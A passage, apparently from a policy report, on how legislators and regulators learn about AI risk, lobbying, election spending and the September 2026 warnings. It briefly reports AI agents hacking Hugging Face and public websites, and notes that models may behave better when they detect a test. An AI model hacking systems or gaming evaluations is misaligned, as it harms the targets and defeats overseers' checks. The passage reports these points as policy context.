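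Field took this as a reason to teach the basic concepts first. That may be right, but as in the surveys of science knowledge, the attitude may have come before the experts' unfamiliarity with them. An expert who thinks the subject is far-fetched has little reason to learn its vocabulary.

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, published by the Forecasting Research Institute in 2024, reports what happened when people did learn the arguments. The institute recruited 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them forecasters with excellent records. The two groups spent eight weeks in 2023 in an adversarial collaboration, reading each other's arguments, discussing them, and looking for events that would change their minds.

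| Median estimate of the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Worried group | 25% | 20% |
| Sceptical group | 0.1% | 0.12% |

The participants learned a lot but hardly changed their beliefs, and the worried group still put the risk more than 150 times higher than the sceptics did. The two sides had different general views of how the world changes and how much evidence an unprecedented claim needs. The institute found little sign that they disagreed because they had misunderstood each other or hadn't engaged with the arguments.

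The project had only 22 participants, chosen because they disagreed so strongly. A legislator who has never thought about the question has no long-held estimate to defend, so a briefing might change her views more. She might also simply adopt the first estimate she hears.

AI has since advanced faster than forecasters expected. In a tournament the same institute ran in 2022, forecasters with strong records gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and specialists gave it 8.6%. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025, and models have long since passed that level. But when the institute reviewed the tournament, it found that people who had been more accurate about the near term did not hold noticeably different views on long-term risk. The sceptics' record is a good reason to doubt anyone who tells legislators that dangerous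 capabilities are decades away, but it is much weaker evidence about whether those capabilities would end in catastrophe.

### Which warnings move the public

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 members of the public. It found that warnings about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people, while warnings about existential risk had the least in every demographic group.

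Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies protest movements, later ran a larger test. Its funding proposal, Manifund's *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, noted that people tell pollsters they are worried about AI but seldom act on it. In a preregistered trial published in March 2026, the group randomly assigned 3,467 British adults to read about different harms from AI, then measured their willingness to act. Environmental damage scored highest on its index, at 100 points, while job losses scored 58, harm to relationships 38 and human extinction 14. More than a quarter of all participants signed a real petition for AI regulation.

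ControlAI used a message about extinction to persuade about half of the politicians it met, which is hard to reconcile with that 14. One explanation is that a conversation can answer objections that a short text can't, as Costello and colleagues found with conspiracy theories. Another is that national security is part of legislators' jobs, so the subject seems less remote to them. But Kertzer found that politicians and the public usually respond to messages in similar ways, which suggests that much of the gap comes from who agreed to meet ControlAI. Randomly assigning similar legislators to briefings on extinction, jobs or children could test this.

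These trials also measure what makes people act, which is different from what they most need to know. A course built around the index would be mostly about the environment and include almost nothing on losing control of AI, even though that may be the hardest part for a legislator to learn about elsewhere. A course can cover both present and distant harms. In experiments with about 10,800 people in Britain and the United States, the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi found that stories about existential risk made people more worried about catastrophe without making them less worried about immediate harms.

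### Whether learning makes people more or less worried

King's College London's *Study points to opportunity for governments to work with public* describes an experiment on workers managed by an algorithm. Reading expert commentary changed their views on governments using AI to make decisions, but good or bad experiences with the algorithm did not. The change was still present days later, even among people who had previously leaned the other way. Sceptics who read about accuracy and consistency became more supportive, while reading about risks such as racial bias had the opposite effect.

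That matches the results of the Pakistani AI workshops. The experiment on workers also suggests that just letting legislators try an AI system, as many courses do, may not change what they want governments to do with it.

Surveys also show that attitudes to AI vary with what people know about it. Stephanie Tully, Chiara Longoni and Gil Appel (2025) found that consumers who understood AI less were usually more willing to use it, partly because it seemed magical to them. In a Pew Research Center survey published in 2025, however, 56% of American AI experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public. Some of that gap must be due to selection, since people who dislike a technology rarely build a career on it.

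Boffa, Levi and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy and found substantial demand for government action, even though most respondents knew little about AI and automation. Many expected these technologies to be bad for workers. If the public already wants rules, a course may do more to change which rules people ask for than to increase the demand.

The Pew survey shows a similar pattern among experts, who were far more optimistic about AI than the public but gave almost the same answer about regulation. Among experts, 56% worried more that the government would not go far enough than that it would go too far, compared with 58% of the public. A legislator could therefore leave a good course less frightened of AI and just as determined to regulate it. If the feedback form asked only how worried she was, whether the course counted as a success would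 depend on who had funded it.

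## Voters, parties and money: why informed politicians still differ

A legislator may finish a course wanting tighter rules on AI, but she still has to decide whether to vote for them, and her voters, party leaders and donors may have views on that. Some of the best evidence on how politicians make this decision comes from an experiment that did not teach them about the policy itself.

### Telling legislators what their voters think

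In the summer of 2008, New Mexico's legislature met in a special session to consider the governor's spending proposals. For *Can Learning Constituency Opinion Affect How Legislators Vote?*, Butler and Nickerson (2011) surveyed 10,690 New Mexicans about the proposals and gave a randomly chosen half of the legislators the results for their own districts. Those legislators were much more likely than the others to vote in line with local opinion.

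A member might like the governor's plan and assume her voters do too, because the activists she meets are enthusiastic. She then learns from the survey that only 40% of the district supports it. She now expects a yes vote to hurt her more with voters, so she votes no. The information has changed her vote without changing her opinion of the plan.

Butler and Nickerson concluded that legislators want to follow public opinion more closely than they do and often don't know what it is. If so, some apparent pressure from voters comes from legislators' guesses about what voters want, which can be wrong. A legislator might oppose an AI bill that her district wants. A good course might also persuade her to support a bill that her district dislikes, and she would then drop her support after seeing a survey.

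The experiment covered one state and one session, and it asked about public spending, on which most people have an opinion. Members of Congress would probably learn less from such results because they commission their own polls. The legislators who received the results also worked in the same building as those who did not, and Coppock (2015), in *Information Spillovers*, reanalyzed the votes with this in mind. If members passed the results to colleagues, as officemates in Zelizer's study seem to have done with his briefings, a simple comparison of the two groups would understate the effect.

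Public opinion on AI is clearest about data centres. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026), a report by an advocacy group that wants tighter rules on campaign money, cites a Gallup poll in which 70% of Americans opposed AI data centres in their area. Opinion on licensing frontier models is harder to measure, since most people know little about the subject and their answers are likely to depend on how the questions are worded. A legislator who receives a survey on licensing should therefore ask to see the wording.

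### Lobbyists as extra staff

Political scientists have usually explained lobbying either as a trade, in which groups give money and get votes, or as persuasion. Neither explains well why lobbyists spend most of their time on politicians who already agree with them. The contributions also look too small to buy votes. Hall and Deardorff (2006), in *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy*, cite an estimate that farm groups won votes on the 1985 farm bill by raising their contributions by only about $180.

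One theory is that lobbying works mainly as a subsidy. To influence policy, a legislator needs someone to do the research, draft the amendment and find allies, and her office never has enough time for everything she cares about. Lobbyists do some of that work for her on the subjects that interest them.

Suppose a congresswoman's office can spend 40 hours a week on new policy. She wants an amendment on hospital costs and another on AI, but each would take 30 hours, so she chooses hospitals. Then a group that favours AI rules offers her research and a draft, which cuts her office's work on the AI amendment to 10 hours, and she can do both. Congress now has an AI amendment to consider that it would not otherwise have had, even though the group did not change her opinions. An outsider may think she is working for the group, although she wanted the amendment before the group offered to help.

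This is roughly what happened when ControlAI helped Alex Sobel with his amendment on shutting down data centres. Shortage of time also explains why the top Democrat on a House committee told Axios in September 2026 that they wanted a special committee on AI. The lawmaker said it "would be a waste" for staff to spend time learning the subject when that panel could do the work (Solender, 2026, *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*).

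The theory implies that more expertise may not bring legislators together. Groups that can afford analysts do most of the teaching, and they teach their allies. Members on each side therefore become better informed, but by different groups, while undecided members, who might gain most, get the least attention. A survey would then find the best-informed legislators furthest apart, as Kahan's team found with the public, even if none of them had reasoned badly.

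AI may be a partial exception to Hall and Deardorff's general account of lobbying. They accept that lobbyists sometimes try to change minds, though under uncommon conditions. More members are still undecided on a new subject, so lobbyists may have more room to persuade them than they do on farm subsidies.

Industry can also teach the people who set the agenda. British ministers held at least 530 meetings with the AI industry and its allies, more than three times as many as ControlAI had held with politicians by May 2026. That count does not show what share of all ministerial meetings were with industry, and some of the meetings must have concerned investment or public services.

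Some American legislators have begun to pool their expertise. Axios' *The exclusive Democratic group chat shaping AI policy* describes a private chat of nine state lawmakers from seven states, founded by Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly. Bores said lobbyists were going from state to state and sometimes telling different people different things. Members compare what they hear and share draft language. While working on New York's AI safety law, the RAISE Act, Bores and his co-sponsor dropped a section on outside audits that they thought had become too weak. They did so partly because colleagues in the chat feared that other states would treat it as the most a law could demand.

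The chat gives a legislator an easy way to check what she is taught about AI, at no cost to the public. But it had no Republican members when Axios reported on it, so it helps one party's lawmakers agree with each other.

### Five politicians who know the technology

If technical understanding settled AI policy questions, politicians trained in computing or science should want similar laws. The table compares four members of the US House of Representatives with Bores.

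| Politician | Training | Party | Main AI bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jay Obernolte, California | Master's degree in artificial intelligence; ran a video game company | Republican | FRONTIER Act, which he championed in September 2026 with the Democrat Lori Trahan |
| Ted Lieu, California | Degree in computer science, then law | Democrat | A bill with the Republican Nathaniel Moran to make developers build in a "kill switch" that a person can operate |
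| Bill Foster, Illinois | Doctorate in physics; worked at a particle accelerator laboratory | Democrat | Chip Security Act of 2025, to check where exported AI chips end up |
| Don Beyer, Virginia | Car dealer who began a master's in machine learning in his seventies | Democrat | AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2023, to make developers disclose more about their models |
| Alex Bores, New York | Master's degree in computer science; worked at the data company Palantir | Democrat | RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027 |

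The four House members all sat on a bipartisan House task force on AI in 2024, which Obernolte and Lieu led. They heard from the same experts and agreed on a joint report, but later promoted different laws.

A legislator could vote for all of these bills, since each addresses a different way AI might go wrong. Lieu's deals with a system that people need to stop, Foster's with chips that reach a rival country, and Beyer's with a public that cannot see how companies build their models. Technical training may help explain why these politicians chose AI as a subject and why their bills name specific mechanisms, but it does not determine which danger should come first.

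The sharpest disagreement is about who should regulate AI. In 2025 Obernolte defended a proposal to bar states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years, because he wanted one national standard. Bores was then writing the kind of state law the proposal would have blocked. Both understand how a neural network learns, but they can't work out from that whether Albany or Washington should write the rules, or how long a state should wait for Congress.

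Bores's values affected his career before he wrote any AI law. He left Palantir during Donald Trump's first term over what he said were concerns about its work on immigration enforcement (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi 2026, *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud*), while many engineers with the same training stayed.

Five people are a weak sample, and only one of them is a Republican, so his differences from the others could be personal. All five also chose to enter politics and then to work on AI, which most technically trained people do not. The comparison shows that experts can support quite different bills, but not how far apart these five would have been without their expertise. A vote may also not reveal what an expert thinks, as when Bill Cassidy, a doctor, voted for a health secretary he doubted.

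### Agreement on the problem, disagreement on the remedy

A survey of state legislators distinguishes concern about AI from willingness to regulate it, which the five cases do not. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff emailed 7,355 legislators in December 2021, as a follow-up to the webinar experiment, and received 129 replies from 44 states. They published the results in *How New Issues Become Polarized* in January 2026.

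| Legislators' answers | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| AI's social and ethical risks are a major concern | 76% | 70% |
| Prefer formal government regulation | 67% | 38% |
| Risks outweigh benefits when police use AI | 51% | 18% |
| Risks outweigh benefits in autonomous weapons | 65% | 29% |
| Risks outweigh benefits in self-driving vehicles | 28% | 31% |

Nearly two-thirds of the whole group thought it better to start regulating AI now than to wait, and the parties did not differ significantly on this. They disagreed about how to regulate it. Most Republicans preferred looser forms of oversight, and 8% preferred to let industry regulate itself. Republicans also ranked private companies much higher as sources of advice, and were about 31 percentage points less supportive of building up the government's own expertise in AI. Legislators can therefore agree that AI is risky and still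 reject the other party's choice of who should teach them about it.

When asked whom to consult on ethical and social questions, Democrats and Republicans both ranked academics second on average.

Only about 2% of those invited answered, and they answered before ChatGPT existed, so the percentages are weak evidence about legislators today. The researchers' four case studies are more useful because they follow real bills. In Idaho in 2019, a Republican sponsor wanted to regulate software that estimates whether a defendant is safe to release before trial. Supporters first argued that the software could be racially biased, and some colleagues objected. The sponsor then stressed that nobody could see how the software weighed each factor. The legislature removed the requirement to show that the tools were free of bias, kept a requirement to make them open to public inspection, and passed the bill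 unanimously.

Money and expertise both played a part in Idaho. The head of a trade group for bail insurers took a central role in drafting the bill. Bail insurers would lose business if courts released more defendants without bail, so they had good reason to dislike the software, whatever its technical faults.

Colorado's parties split more sharply over an AI bill in 2021 than over one in 2022. The 2021 bill, on AI in insurance pricing, set ten insurance associations against a dozen civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups. No academics testified, and it passed on a party-line vote. In 2022, six academics testified for limits on facial recognition, only two witnesses opposed the bill, and more Republicans supported it. Jacobson and colleagues think the academics may have helped, but the weak opposition could explain the added support just as well, since the insurers had a strong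 lobby and the facial recognition companies did not.

They expected such openings to close as lobbying became better organised and legislators moved from general worries to specific powers. Teachers can delay that by avoiding party labels, but they may have to be vague to get agreement. Idaho's law passed because it no longer dealt with its supporters' original problem.

### Seventy-nine million dollars

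By 2026 the AI industry had organised and was on both sides. Much of its election money went through super PACs, committees that may spend unlimited sums on American elections if they act independently of candidates. The AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, according to a tracker cited in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

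Leading the Future, the larger network, wants light regulation and national rules that override state laws. Its donors include Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each. Public First, which has significant backing from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards. According to the Campaign Legal Center, AI companies and their leaders have given more than $180 million to super PACs and to groups that can hide their donors. This figure is larger because it includes all money given, whether or not it had been spent on a race.

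The biggest fight was over Bores, who came second in the June 2026 Democratic primary for a Manhattan congressional district. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First about $15 million for him. Using federal filings, Sledge (2026) calculated in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that the two networks spent $21.3 million on him, out of $50.7 million on all the primaries.

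The politician's defeat doesn't show that the industry punished him for his knowledge of AI, because the side that supported him spent nearly twice as much as the side that opposed him. Opponents of the RAISE Act spent $8 million, but the nominee, Micah Lasher, also campaigned on AI safety and may support similar laws.

The money may still deter other lawmakers from trying to regulate AI, as Bores warned it would. If he was right, the effect would be bills that nobody introduced, which wouldn't show up in election results. A state legislator who has learned enough to draft a good bill might read about the Manhattan race and work on something else.

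That threat probably weakened in the autumn. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats. The most it spent on a competitive race was $4.8 million, for a Senate candidate in South Carolina who lost. Her opponent had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". On election day, voters also rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures. Sledge found that by late October only 5% of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races, and observers told him the industry had realised how unpopular it was. Spending in safe seats makes sense as a way to build good relations with candidates who are going to win anyway.

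### One warning in September

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had just left Anthropic after four months and given up his shares, wrote on X that people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Several current Anthropic employees, including Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, publicly agreed. That weekend Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, called for the race to build more powerful AI to slow down.

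Within days, dozens of members of Congress had called for urgent action. Solender reports that most were Democrats and a handful were Republicans. Representative Johnny Olszewski, a Democrat, wanted urgent action, and the Republican Anna Paulina Luna asked for a special session on AI. Senator Ruben Gallego proposed a bipartisan joint committee. Moran, the Republican behind the kill-switch bill, asked for "deliberate, thoughtful, and prudent policymaking".

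Others were unmoved. The senior Democrat who did not want to spend staff time on AI said of Coxon, "I think he's wrong", and added that people who make such extreme predictions usually damage their own credibility. Ben, the hypothetical legislator who distrusted a government scientist, would react the same way. A warning that sounds implausible can make listeners think less of the speaker instead of convincing them that the danger is greater, and repeating it will not help.

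Bernie Sanders invited senators of both parties to a private one-hour briefing on 16 September. Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, lists three speakers: Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks; Max Tegmark, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute; and Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who helped investigate an incident in which OpenAI's AI agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Tegmark said afterwards that concern was finally breaking through in Washington, according to Cirrone (2026), in *MIT professor says AI risks are uniting Bernie Sanders, Steve Bannon*. He is not a neutral judge of the briefing's success, because he helped give it and wants a federal agency to approve AI the way one already approves drugs.

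The leaders who set the legislative calendar did not change their plans. Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, scheduled a narrow bill on data centres but no broader bill on AI. He told CNN that Congress should not smother American innovation. The House was about to go into recess for six weeks, until after the election.

Worried members also had no single bill to unite behind. Everyone involved could follow the technical issues, but they disagreed about talks in the Senate Commerce Committee. Gold and Wu (2026) report in *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* that OpenAI was the strongest supporter of the talks, while Anthropic, Democrats and safety groups feared that the talks would let companies police themselves.

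Trump went further than Johnson. Edelson (2026) reports in *Battle over AI escalates and Trump attacks those demanding restrictions* that on 14 September he wrote that there was a "sick conspiracy" against AI and data centres, that the government already had enough power over the companies, and that only China was happy about the attacks. In another post he compared the idea of AI destroying humanity to the Russia investigation and his impeachments, which he calls hoaxes. The posts were a very clear elite cue to Republican members.

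On 29 September, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments by AI companies. Reuters reported that the White House said on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Hiring auditors is a real step if they can see the models and publish what they find. But nobody voted on the accord, and companies can abandon its commitments without breaking the law.

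In late November four senators who sit with the Democrats, Mark Kelly, Brian Schatz, Chris Van Hollen and Sanders, called for immediate restrictions. According to *The flashing red lights couldn't be brighter* (Mills, 2026), they were responding to Axios reports that staff at OpenAI and Anthropic increasingly feared their most powerful models could not be released safely. Schatz called it indefensible to wait until the next year. By early December Congress had not passed the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act, the SAFE AI Act or the bill by Sanders and Greg Casar to ban superintelligence.

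### How much of this was information?

The warning won attention, the first of the five steps, but it is much harder to find anyone whose policy preference it changed. Sanders was already promoting a pause on AI development in August. Lieu and Moran's bill and the FRONTIER Act also existed before Coxon wrote his post, and *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) describes the warnings as giving new life to existing proposals. This resembles Hall and Deardorff's subsidy, since members who already wanted to act received publicity and expert witnesses for their bills.

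The post also contained little technical information. It mainly reported what the builders of AI believed, much as the Czech researchers told people what doctors thought of a vaccine. Legislators who trusted AI researchers could reasonably take it seriously, but those who suspected the researchers of self-promotion learned only that some of them said they were frightened.

Incidents also influenced politicians, separately from insiders' warnings. When Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, pressed Senate leaders for a vote on their bill to have the government assess AI systems, their letter cited swarms of AI agents that had hacked public websites. Hacks are easier to verify than insiders' fears, and may have persuaded Republicans whom the insiders could not. But Sanders included both subjects in the same briefing, so nobody can separate their effects on the senators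 who attended.

Voters' dislike of data centres may explain why the only AI bill Johnson scheduled was about them. The approaching election gave members a reason to sound concerned but also a reason to postpone a vote. Many Democrats described AI regulation as work for 2027, if they won a majority. Kelly and his colleagues made their November statements after the midterms, so those statements, at least, were not meant to win votes in that election. Mills notes, however, that the issue is gaining ground among Democrats ahead of the 2028 presidential race.

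The accord is the hardest event to explain. Trump may have read the warnings and grown more worried. He may also have wanted to answer public concern without a law, which fits his claim that his existing powers were sufficient. Companies had their own reasons to prefer promises to a statute. His posts two weeks earlier make a change of belief the less likely explanation but do not rule it out.

Sanders could have tested his briefing by choosing the first invitees at random, but even a large effect on co-sponsorship would leave most of the obstacles to a bill on frontier AI in place. The bill would still need a Speaker willing to schedule it, usually 60 votes in the Senate, and either the signature of a president who has called the danger a hoax or a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override his veto.

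## Teaching legislators and regulators

If a Speaker did schedule a bill on frontier AI, some of the members voting on it would never have tried a chatbot. Several politicians in important posts told Axios in September 2026 that they rarely or never use AI. Roger Wicker, who chairs the Senate Armed Services Committee, answered "Heavens no". Frank Pallone, the top Democrat on the House committee that handles much of technology law, did not think he had ever used it. Rosa DeLauro, the top Democrat on the House committee that writes spending bills, said she needed a "primer". Mike Johnson, the Speaker, had said in late 2025 that he didn't think he had used AI either.

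Age only partly explains which politicians use AI. Bobby Scott, a 79-year-old congressman, uses it every day, while Andy Beshear, Kentucky's 48-year-old governor, mostly sees it at the top of Google search results. The politicians were answering reporters' questions, so counting their answers doesn't show what share of Congress avoids AI.

### Do lawmakers need to use AI to regulate it?

Jim Banks, a Republican senator, told Otterbein and colleagues that experience with AI helps when writing laws about it. Pallone's office said that nobody needs to take heroin to know that the government should regulate it. Tim Kaine, a Democratic senator, said he had read a lot about AI and trusted his own judgement.

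Pallone has a point, since drug regulators rely on trials rather than on taking the drugs. But AI models, unlike drugs, improve every few months, so a legislator who only reads about them may have an outdated picture of them. Kaine said the only AI he really knew was a tool that summarised his emails and often got them wrong. Anyone with that experience could reasonably conclude that AI is unreliable and doubt that newer models can discover weaknesses in encryption.

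Using a chatbot would correct only part of that impression. McDaniel (2026) reported in *As Congress confronts AI, Senate lawmakers are shut off* that Senate offices have tools like ChatGPT but may not use the more advanced ones at the centre of the safety debate. Even Senator John Hickenlooper of Colorado, who says he uses AI for everything, cannot try those tools on his office's work.

Using AI also teaches legislators little about its rare failures. If a model does something dangerous once in 10,000 tasks, a senator who gives it ten tasks a day would wait more than two years, on average, to see it happen. In the King's College experiment, good or bad experiences with an algorithm did not change what people wanted governments to do with AI. Legislators would probably learn more from a supervised demonstration than from a subscription. They could choose a task, watch an AI agent carry it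 out, and then read the records of cases in which similar agents went wrong.

### Five ways to inform a legislature

A legislature can get technical understanding from short courses, specialists placed with it, a standing office, members who are experts themselves, or a dedicated committee. Nobody appears to have published a randomised test of whether any of these changed a governance decision, so the last column is a judgement based on how each method works.

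| Method | Scale and cost | Who pays | Steps it helps most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-day course for staff | A few dozen people a year | A university and its donors | Learning |
| Specialist placed in an office | One salary per office, usually for a year | Mostly foundations | Learning, official act |
| Standing advisory office | 143 staff and about $22 million a year in the largest American case | The legislature | Learning, belief |
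| Expert colleague | Little beyond the cost of briefing papers | University researchers | Attention, belief |
| Select committee | Perhaps a dozen or two members, with their own staff | The legislature | Attention, and official act if it can write bills |

Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI has run a boot camp for congressional staff since 2022. Aides from both parties spend three days on campus with researchers and other experts. Teaching aides makes sense because they write the memos and draft the amendments, and they can spare three days more easily than a senator can. But aides change jobs often, and those who are convinced still have to persuade the member of Congress they work for.

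The institute also has policy goals. In 2020 it led a campaign for a national computing service for university AI researchers, and the proposal later became a federal pilot programme. Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn and an investor in AI companies, has chaired its advisory council. As with the judges' economics course, the institute could teach every lesson accurately and still spend more time on some subjects than others. An aide might hear much more about why universities need computing power than about when a government should delay a model's release.

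### A specialist down the hall

TechCongress, a non-profit, has placed technologists in congressional offices since 2016, usually for a year. Fellows join the staff and work on whatever the member needs, so they can both teach the office about technology and help it act on what it learns, for example by drafting an amendment within two days of the member deciding she wants one.

Privacy researcher Christopher Soghoian joined Senator Ron Wyden's office as a TechCongress fellow in 2017 and stayed on as an adviser. In 2018 Wyden publicly challenged mobile phone companies over the sale of customers' location data. The companies promised to stop selling it to middlemen, and in 2024 the Federal Communications Commission fined them nearly $200 million. Wyden was already one of the Senate's leading critics of surveillance, so Soghoian probably did little to change his beliefs, but having a specialist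 on staff helped him act on them, much as Hall and Deardorff would expect.

The Horizon Institute for Public Service, founded in 2022, places people with expertise in AI and other new technologies in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. Much of its money came from Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, a foundation that also funds research on catastrophic risks from AI. Critics objected in 2023 that one donor's priorities might shape the advice that legislators receive. Horizon says that it doesn't direct its fellows' work. Even if that is true, the objection stands, because Horizon chooses the fellows. A legislature could avoid the problem by paying for the same posts itself, and an office that takes a free fellow can at least ask who funds the position.

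### The office that Congress closed

Congress once had its own experts in the Office of Technology Assessment, which opened in 1974 and studied subjects from acid rain to the accuracy of lie detectors. In *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI*, Moran (2026) argues for rebuilding the office because it gave lawmakers a source of information besides the industry. He writes that six of the largest technology companies together employ about 350 lobbyists, or one for every 1.5 members of Congress.

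Twelve members of Congress, half from each party, oversaw the Office of Technology Assessment, so neither party could easily dismiss its reports as partisan. In 1983 the office found little evidence that lie detectors worked for screening employees, and in 1988 Congress banned most private employers from using them for that purpose. Trade unions had also campaigned for the ban, so the report was probably one influence among several.

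Balanced reports did not protect the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) from political opposition. In 1984 an OTA paper by the physicist Ashton Carter concluded that a near-perfect missile shield was too remote a prospect to guide national policy. Reagan had promised such a shield the year before, and the Pentagon asked the office to withdraw the paper. The office refused, and some conservatives came to see it as an opponent. When Republicans won both chambers of Congress in the 1994 elections, they stopped funding the office, and it closed in 1995.

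Moran, who writes for a group that campaigns against corporate influence in government, calls OTA's closure a victory for ignorance. The Republicans had promised to cut spending, starting with Congress's own, and argued that other bodies could do OTA's work. They also complained, fairly, that OTA was slow. Its major studies often took more than a year, and legislators sometimes received them after the decision had been made. Such delays would be a serious problem today, because a study of AI models begun in early 2025 would have described systems that few people still used by the time it was published.

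The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, has done some of this work since it opened a science and technology team in 2019. In Britain, MPs and peers who admired OTA set up the Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology (POST) in 1989. Donations funded it at first, and Parliament later took over. POST is much smaller than OTA was, and its best-known product is a four-page note, which outside experts review before publication. Short notes are easier to keep up to date than long studies. But POST doesn't recommend policies, so someone who reads a note on AI may still want to know what to do, like the parliamentarian who interrupted García Martínez to ask.

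### Colleagues who know the science

Legislators rely on one another for advice, as Zelizer found among officemates. Rutgers Policy Lab's *Role of State Legislators with STEM Backgrounds in Advancing Evidence-Informed AI Legislation* (2024) describes a plan by Anna Dulencin and Itzhak Yanovitzky to use that reliance. They cite earlier work in which state legislators trained in science or engineering served as trusted sources for their colleagues. They proposed to list every state legislator in the country trained in science, engineering or health care, and to track every state bill on AI. They would then send the listed legislators a policy brief each quarter and record which bills those legislators sponsored.

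The project would cost little, and it could help with getting a busy member's attention and being believed, the two steps where outsiders struggle most. A member may believe a colleague when he would doubt a professor. The researchers also plan to count official acts, which is unusual. However, engineers in a legislature differ from lawyers in many ways besides their training, so comparing the two groups would not show what the briefs achieved. The researchers could measure that by sending the briefs to a randomly chosen half of the trained legislators and comparing them with the other half. They would also need to track those legislators' colleagues, since the theory is that knowledge spreads to them.

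Jay Obernolte and Alex Bores both have technical training, but they disagree about state AI laws. The briefs would therefore need to go to trained members of both parties. Otherwise, they would mostly help one side prepare its arguments.

### A committee of its own

Proposals for a special AI committee address a different obstacle, which is that several congressional committees share the subject and none has to make it a priority. *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI* (Keith, 2026) reported in September that Senator Ben Ray Luján, a Democrat, wanted a dedicated panel to coordinate policy. *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance* (Center for American Progress, 2026) argues for a committee of both chambers to deal with automated AI research, in which AI systems improve AI.

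Hickenlooper took up the idea after the midterm elections, which gave Democrats control of the next Senate. On 19 November he wrote to Chuck Schumer and Chris Van Hollen, rivals for majority leader, asking them to consider a select committee with the "power and resources" to help the Senate keep pace with AI (Senator Hickenlooper's office, 2026). *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* (Associated Press, 2026) describes the letter as part of a wider debate among Senate Democrats about how to set rules quickly.

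In 2023 Chuck Schumer, then Senate majority leader, held nine closed forums to teach senators about AI, where they heard from more than 150 experts, advocates and company leaders. The road map that followed in May 2024 called for much more spending on AI research and left most of the lawmaking to the existing committees, none of which got a broad AI law through the Senate.

A select committee would do better only if it had the right powers. The House select committee on climate, which ran from 2019 to 2022, could hold hearings and publish recommendations but could not send a bill to the floor. A committee like that helps members notice an issue and learn about it. One that can write bills could also help Congress pass a law, but the chairs of existing committees may resist because they would lose jurisdiction.

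Hickenlooper also writes in his letter that the committee would help make Democrats the party Americans trust on AI. That is a sensible way to win Democratic votes for the committee, but it gives Republicans a reason to distrust whatever the committee teaches. The bipartisan panel Luján has called for would avoid this problem if enough Republicans joined.

### What a regulator can do with a lesson

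Suppose a congresswoman and a regulator both learn that a company may test an early version of a model and release a later one. If the law lets the regulator demand documents, she can ask the company that week which version it tested, and the company has to answer. The congresswoman can send the same letter, but she cannot compel a reply on her own, and she would need hundreds of colleagues to agree to pass a law requiring one.

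A regulator's mandate lets her act more directly on what she learns, but it also limits what she can do. She may become convinced that a new kind of model is dangerous and find that no law covers it. American regulators have had less freedom to interpret old laws broadly since 2024, when the Supreme Court ended judicial deference to agencies' readings of unclear statutes. What a regulator learns about problems outside her mandate is useful mainly if she can pass it on to legislators.

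Regulators have other advantages as students. Many are career officials who stay through several elections, so they can build on earlier lessons, and they work with lawyers and technical staff who can check what they learn. They also face less direct pressure from parties and donors than legislators do.

Regulators spend much of their time with the industry they regulate and depend on it for facts about AI. In *Making AI policy*, Grossmann (2025) interviewed Chinnu Parinandi, a political scientist who had studied 181 state AI bills from 2018 to 2022. Parinandi said that regulators work best when they can foresee what a rule would do and know what the public and the companies want. On AI, they know a little about what the companies want and not much else. He also pointed out that very few companies build the technology. That should make coordinating with them easy, but if they all take the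 same position, a regulator will find it hard to change their minds and may have nobody else to ask.

Regulators' training should cover who has an interest in how they regulate. Parinandi recalled that in the early twentieth century electricity companies lobbied state governments to regulate them, partly because city politicians had been forcing prices down. State commissions gave the industry rules it could plan around. A company that asks for regulation may be sincere and still ask for rules that suit it.

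### Train the officials or hire the specialists?

An agency can teach AI to the officials it has or recruit people who already know it. Suppose, with an invented figure, that a company reports that its model refuses 99% of requests for help with a weapon. An official with no technical background can learn in an hour to ask how many times an attacker may try. If each attempt has a separate 1% chance of success, someone who tries 100 times has about a 63% chance of getting through at least once. (The chance that all 100 attempts fail is 0.99 multiplied by itself 100 times, or about 37%.)

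She cannot learn in an hour whether the 99% is correct. The model may behave better when it detects a test, and the company's testers may have missed a trick that a determined attacker would find. Checking the figure requires people who can run their own tests, and they are expensive because AI companies want to hire them too.

Britain chose to hire experts for its AI Security Institute, which was founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute with £100 million. The institute recruited researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and by 2025 it had more than 100 technical staff. It has tested leading models before release, but only with the companies' agreement, and it cannot stop a release.

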